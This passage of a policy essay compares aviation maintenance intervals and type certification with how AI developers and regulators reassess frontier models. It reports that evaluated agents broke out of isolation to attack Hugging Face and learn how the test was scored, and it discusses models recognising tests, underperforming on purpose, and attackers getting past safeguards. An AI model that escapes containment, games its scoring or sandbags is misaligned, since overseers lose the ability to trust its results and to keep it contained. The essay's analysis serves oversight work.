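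None of the five changes shortened a fixed interval, and four of them removed a number that outsiders could have used to check whether a test was due. This doesn't prove that the companies test less, since a developer that releases a model every few weeks and tests each one will do more evaluations than the old rules required. But the companies published little evidence about how fast risks had changed between earlier tests, which is the kind of evidence an airline needs to extend an interval.

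### Reassessment after an event

Anthropic's closest equivalent to an inspection after a hard landing is an update between Risk Reports. The only updates with a deadline are those for models used only by its staff. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks.

The 30 days start with the determination, so a slow internal decision delays publication without breaking the rule. The model can stay in use in the meantime. Effective compute rises by about 20% in 30 days if it grows ninefold a year, and by about 44% if it grows 81-fold. However, the deadline is for publication, and Anthropic may have finished its own analysis much earlier.

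According to Anthropic, the next Risk Report must look back at decisions made between reports to use such models internally, and cover noteworthy changes to safeguards and temporary lapses. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious incident or near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report early, even if the incident involved a similar model rather than the signatory's own. Similarly, after a failure on one aircraft, aviation authorities may order inspections of every aircraft with the same part.

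Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The first report is due within two days of a company learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for some other serious harms. Until the problem is resolved, the company must send further reports at least every four weeks. The code sets these deadlines for reporting, but it gives a company a reasonable time to update its safety analysis. That is vaguer than a requirement to inspect an aircraft before its next flight.

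*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that an auditor's findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them fails. Each finding would include its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid. The proposal combines periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that can change daily.

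Suppose auditors find that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack with a budget of 10 million tokens and no internet access. If the developer raises the budget to 100 million, the finding no longer applies, even though the model's weights and the date of the next audit haven't changed. Similarly, a standard US airworthiness certificate has no expiry date, but it remains in effect only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

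The conditions would need careful drafting. If every small software update invalidated a finding, auditors would spend their time renewing certificates, and developers would learn to ignore the lapses. Broad conditions would let a company argue that nothing important had changed. Automatic monitoring can detect a new token limit much more easily than a privately shared jailbreak. Boeing's conclusion about the MD-11 bearing would have been easier to challenge if it had listed what had to stay true of the lugs after the race broke.

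### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

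METR's investigation, published in August, is the clearest example of a reassessment that followed. It examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, much as investigators examine a broken part before deciding which other aircraft to inspect. Independent bodies with legal powers investigate aviation accidents, whereas METR is a nonprofit.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August. The Critical rating it gave Astra in September is less clearly a response to the break-in, because its existing rules already required it to assess a new frontier model. OpenAI's companion policy allows further tests when a model's risks may have changed, but that wording sets no deadline after an incident.

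The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to apply to an event like this, if the code covers the model involved. These reports go to the authorities, so the public can't easily tell whether one led to a new safety analysis.

Reassessing only the agents would also have been too narrow, because the break-in undermined the assumption that the test environment kept them isolated. Other evaluations that relied on the same environment may have had the same weakness, and agents that could find out how a test was scored may have produced misleading results. OpenAI would need to recheck those evaluations, even where nobody had noticed a problem, by the same reasoning that led the FAA to order inspections across the MD-11 fleet.

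## Where the comparison fails

Aircraft inspection, whether triggered by a number of flights, a date or a sensor reading, depends on four facts: parts wear out, airlines fly many aircraft of the same design, a crack doesn't change when someone looks for it, and an authority can stop an aircraft from flying. AI models differ on all four points. Published comparisons of aviation and AI discuss some of these differences, mostly in connection with approval before use.

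### New abilities instead of lost ones

Mechanics usually look for parts that no longer work as well as they should, whereas AI evaluators look for models that have gained the ability to do something harmful. This is a reason to doubt that ideas about wear can help much in deciding when to reassess a model.

The method of calculating an interval still applies despite that doubt, because a crack also grows. An engineer needs a detectable size, a critical size and a growth rate, and the arithmetic is the same whether damage or skill is growing.

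A badly done capability evaluation has a different effect from a badly done test of a backup pump. If a mechanic connects the pump wrongly, it doesn't run and someone investigates, so the mistake causes a false alarm. A careless capability evaluation, like a careless search for cracks, instead makes it look as if there is nothing to find. Evaluators can guard against this by showing that the task was possible, for example by having a skilled person complete it with the same tools.

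The incentives differ as well. An airline loses money when a crack grows, but an AI developer earns money by making models more capable, and many abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Engineers can treat a crack's growth rate as determined by the metal and how the aircraft is flown, but a developer partly chooses how fast its models improve and can shorten its own warning period by training the next model sooner.

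### A new model as a new aircraft type

An authority has to approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. This approval, called type certification, is separate from the inspection of individual aircraft. A newly trained model is arguably a new design too, and if so, developers should copy type certification rather than inspection intervals.

Most published comparisons start with how aircraft are approved. Alp's *Testing in Aircraft Design and Manufacturing*, a study for Microsoft, lists four purposes of aircraft testing: developing a design, verifying that it works, showing that it meets the regulations, and checking that the finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. Only the last of these resembles a maintenance inspection.

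An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) makes a similar comparison with flight testing. Test pilots begin with a short flight around the airfield and work towards the design's limits in small steps, and the results determine what ordinary pilots may do. The article adds that an AI system's limits may be harder to map, and may keep changing if the system keeps learning. Most deployed models don't keep learning, so their limits change mainly through better tools and prompts.

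Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring a US regulator's approval for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, once before training and again before release. The developer would predict the model's abilities at several points during training. If it overestimated them, it would have to pay for safeguards it didn't need, and if it underestimated them, the regulator might pause the training. Before release, the developer would carry out an agreed set of experiments, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them, ideally without telling the developer which ones.

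Salvador doesn't think the certificate needs regular renewal, but still wants the regulator and developer to retest released models periodically with the best available elicitation. The regulator would also collect incident reports and inspect the developer's sites, and could order a recall.

Slow review is a serious problem for approval. Salvador notes that the US drug regulator's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. METR assessed two successive Anthropic models three months apart in 2026. At that pace, a developer would have three newer models ready before an 11-month review of the first had finished. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on studies of eight fields, concludes that strict testing before use gives strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. Microsoft has an interest in the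 question because it would have to follow such rules, but Salvador, who favours approval, also calls the delay a deep challenge.

Aviation regulators also have reason to look beyond approval. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) argued that the FAA's certification service should give priority to aircraft already in use, because most of the aircraft that would fly in the next ten years either existed already or would follow approved designs. The certification service had spent 35% of its 1997 budget on aircraft in use and 53% on certification.

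That argument is weaker for AI because models are in service for less time. An airliner that flies for 25 years, with a heavy check every two years, gets about 12 of them after a single design approval. A model on the market for one year, with a reassessment every six months, gets about two, and its developer may evaluate several new models in the same period.

A compute trigger serves a different purpose from a limit in flight hours. It is closer to the US regulation that requires a new type certificate when a design change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate almost everything again. Anthropic's old fourfold compute rule similarly determined when a successor was too different to rely on its predecessor's results. Calendar limits still work much as they do in aviation, because they apply to models already in use.

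Many AI releases also fall between a new design and an unchanged one. The NTSB has said that decisions about aircraft derived from an approved type must consider service history and new knowledge. By the same reasoning, a developer should check what users have discovered about the earlier model before relying on its evaluation for an updated one.

### Aircraft software and the 248-day fault

Aircraft contain a lot of software, but mechanics don't inspect it for wear, because a program is the same after 10,000 hours as when new. Authorities approve the software and then control changes to it. An AI model is also software, so perhaps developers need only a strict process for approving changes.

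A fault in the Boeing 787 is an exception. According to the FAA's order in the Federal Register (2015), the units controlling the aircraft's generators contained a software counter that ran while they had power. After 248 days of continuous power, the counter would pass the largest number it could hold and the unit would switch to a failsafe mode. If someone had turned on the four main units at the same time, all four would switch to this mode together, even in flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, and the pilots could lose control.

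The figure of 248 days fits a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2^31, a common limit in computing:

2^31 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 248.6 days

Boeing had found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which took an hour of labour and cost $85. The overflow occurred after 248 days of continuous power, so an operator that missed one shutdown but did the next on time would still have had eight days to spare.

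The mechanic turned off the power at a set interval to reset a counter, and didn't inspect anything. The task was also temporary. In 2018 the FAA gave operators 12 months to install corrected software, and once they had installed it they could stop the shutdowns. Change control then replaced the interval, since operators could use later versions only if the FAA, or a unit at Boeing with delegated authority, had approved them as part of the aircraft's design.

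The 787's problem came from a stored number that grew while the program ran, not from wear. A model's weights don't change in use, but the software around the model can accumulate data. An AI agent that works for weeks may save notes and instructions, and a mistake or a malicious instruction saved on the first day can affect everything it does later. Restarting the agent with an empty memory would serve the same purpose as the 787's shutdown. Nobody has a figure like the 787's 248 days for such agents, so any restart interval would be a guess.

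Change control is enough for most aircraft software because engineers have checked the program thoroughly against a description of what it should do. For the most critical programs, the industry standard DO-178C requires engineers to link every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a defect even if it works. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that engineers can't trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements in this way. Developers don't have a full list of what a model can do, so an unchanged model can still surprise them, which is a good reason to schedule reassessments in addition to change control.

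Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the documents that govern an AI system, such as the standing instructions a company gives a model. The proposal borrows from DO-330, a standard for the software tools engineers use during certification. If nothing has changed, a tool keeps its approval. If its surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must work out which earlier evidence still applies.

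Before skipping an update, a developer would have to show that new tools and prompts had not undermined the old result. This requirement would tighten the EU code's exception for unchanged models.

Zietsman also scored 34 governance documents and found that none stated when it would need review. Zietsman designed the scoring method and used AI models as the raters, and acknowledges that this is circular. The finding is still fairly convincing, because anyone can check whether a document contains a review date. But Zietsman goes too far in writing that no AI governance rule requires developers to show that earlier assurances still hold. The EU code comes close to requiring this, since a Model Report must describe the conditions that would invalidate its own justification.

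### Learning from identical copies

Airlines learn about rare faults by comparing many aircraft that have the same design but different histories. Suppose a fault appears in one aircraft in 1,000. An airline with 50 aircraft has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If airlines pool their findings on 5,000 aircraft, the chance is over 99%. In 1998, more than 100 airlines took part to some degree in a data system run by British Airways. According to the National Research Council, the large pool of data made it easier to identify rare problems before they caused a serious accident.

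Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so running the same test on 1,000 of them is little better than repeating it on one. The copies also don't age at different rates, so none can give early warning the way an airline's busiest aircraft do.

A model's users provide more experience than any airline fleet. Millions of people give the same model different tasks, and some find flaws that the evaluators missed. When the developer has a correction, it can update every copy it hosts at once. By contrast, the FAA had to phase in the fan-blade inspections after the Southwest accident.

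Users' experience helps find flaws in the current model but is much less useful for setting the reassessment interval for the next one. If each model counted as one inspection, a developer that released a model every three months would need almost 15 years to match the 59 clean inspections that an aircraft manufacturer might use to justify an interval. By then, the developer's training methods would have changed several times.

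AI developers have two partial substitutes for the busiest aircraft in a fleet. They can release a model to a small group first and watch what the group does with it. They can also watch competitors, since a dangerous ability in the leading model is a reason to retest others that are almost as capable. Both depend on people reporting what they find, which has been a problem in aviation too. The National Research Council counted more than 80 large safety databases, many of them overlapping, and warned that a fault that seemed new might be an old one that one airline had just started reporting.

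### Tests that a model can recognise

Inspecting a crack does not change its length, but a model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Researchers have found that advanced models can often recognise an evaluation, and some behave better when they do. In experiments, models have also deliberately done badly on a test when a high score would have had consequences they were trying to avoid.

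Test results can be misleading, even in large numbers, if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests of whether a model breaks a safety rule. The model recognises 900 of them as tests and follows the rule every time. In the other 100, it breaks the rule twice. The overall rate is 0.2%, but if the 100 unrecognised tests resemble ordinary use, the rate in ordinary use is about 2%, ten times the measured rate. Testing twice as often in the same way would give the same wrong answer.

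Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can also examine how models behave in real use, although privacy rules may limit what they can read. Waiting for real use would be a dangerous way to find out whether a model would help with a biological weapon.

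Evaluators can check a model for hidden abilities by fine-tuning it on examples of the task. In experiments with models that researchers had trained to hide an ability, a few good examples were often enough to reveal it. Whether a model *would* do something harmful is harder to test this way, because fine-tuning may change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. A schedule for capability tests is therefore easier to justify than one for tests of behaviour.

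Developers also respond to tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 months of competition among six fictional developers that adjusted their spending partly in response to benchmark scores. When the evaluator kept its test questions and scoring weights private, the gap between scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to investigate, because the simulation greatly simplifies the market, but the result suggests that keeping tests private is not enough to make scores reliable.

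Developers can have an incentive to get low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, since a high score may require expensive safeguards. An airline that doesn't want to pay for a repair has a similar incentive, but using a worse instrument doesn't make a crack shorter, and another inspector can measure the same crack again. Giving outside evaluators full access to the model would provide a comparable check.

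### Findings that nobody can repair

When a mechanic finds a cracked part, the airline can replace it, and the new part starts a new inspection interval. A dangerous capability is much harder to remove from an AI model. The knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge that could help someone design a pathogen. Researchers have tried to make models forget particular subjects, but later fine-tuning has often brought the knowledge back.

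Developers therefore usually leave the capability in place and build safeguards around it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers that block dangerous answers, restrict who can use it and protect the weights from theft. Aircraft sometimes fly under similar restrictions, such as limits on speed or weight, while engineers work on a permanent repair. The restrictions on an AI model may have to last as long as anyone uses it.

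Once evaluators have confirmed that a model has crossed a capability threshold, they gain little from repeating the same test every six months. It is more useful to check whether the safeguards still work. Safeguards are more like aircraft parts than the model is, because they can fail as attackers learn to get past them or when staff switch them off by mistake. The eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters went unnoticed in ordinary operation, as the failure of a backup pump can.

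Maintenance engineers have a simple way to choose an interval for checking such equipment. If failures are rare and happen at random times, an item that fails between two checks is out of action for half the interval on average, so:

share of time out of action ≈ interval ÷ (2 × average time between failures)

Suppose a filter fails without warning once every five years on average. With a check every six months, it would be broken about 5% of the time, and with a monthly check, about 0.8%. This calculation suits accidental lapses better than jailbreaks, because attackers don't fail at random and may keep a working method secret. A developer would also have to estimate the failure rate, but it can collect data on its own filters much more easily than on how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

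The comparison fails once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning their copies, and the developer can't recall them. An airline also loses control of an aircraft it sells, but the aviation authority can still order the new owner to stop flying it. Preventing harm from open-weight models therefore depends mostly on the assessment before release. Later reassessments can still warn people about a danger and inform decisions about the next release.

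### Who can ground a model

In the United States, an operator may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with an applicable airworthiness directive. If an inspection is overdue, the aircraft stays on the ground, and the FAA can fine the operator or suspend its certificate. By late 2026 some AI rules were also legally binding, but their schedules were looser and the consequences of missing a deadline were less direct.

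| Rule | Legal force in late 2026 | Schedule | What can happen after a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA airworthiness directive | Binding | Set by the FAA for each problem | The aircraft may not fly, and the operator may face a penalty |
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | Binding | None in the Act itself | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
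| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act | Usually six months, with exceptions | The company may have to show compliance in another way |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Three months for summaries of internal-use assessments, or another reasonable schedule | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal, which is the closest these rules come to grounding an aircraft. But the Commission has to decide to do so, whereas an aircraft overdue for work required by an airworthiness directive cannot legally fly even if nobody at the FAA has noticed.

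California's law also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. A voluntary schedule can therefore become enforceable. However, the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An airline can ask the FAA for a different way to comply with a directive, but it can't change the directive.

Government bodies have also started to test models under agreements with developers. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says that the company will apply what it learns from the tests to how it designs,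 tests and deploys its systems. This gives Microsoft outside expertise, but it is a weaker commitment than waiting for permission to release a model.

Aviation regulators share the work of checking aircraft with manufacturers and airlines. The National Research Council recommended that manufacturers and airlines collect and analyse the safety data, because they knew the aircraft best, and that the FAA check their work and order action where necessary. It wanted the system to begin voluntarily, since new regulations would take years. AI developers could reasonably keep doing most of the testing too, but they would still need an authority that could see their data and act on it.

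That authority would also need a standard to enforce. Dave and colleagues call the comparison with aviation imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about airworthiness. They still regard aviation's independent evaluation and mandatory reporting as useful models. Even with a legal deadline, a regulator without an agreed standard would struggle to show that a test done on time had been too weak.
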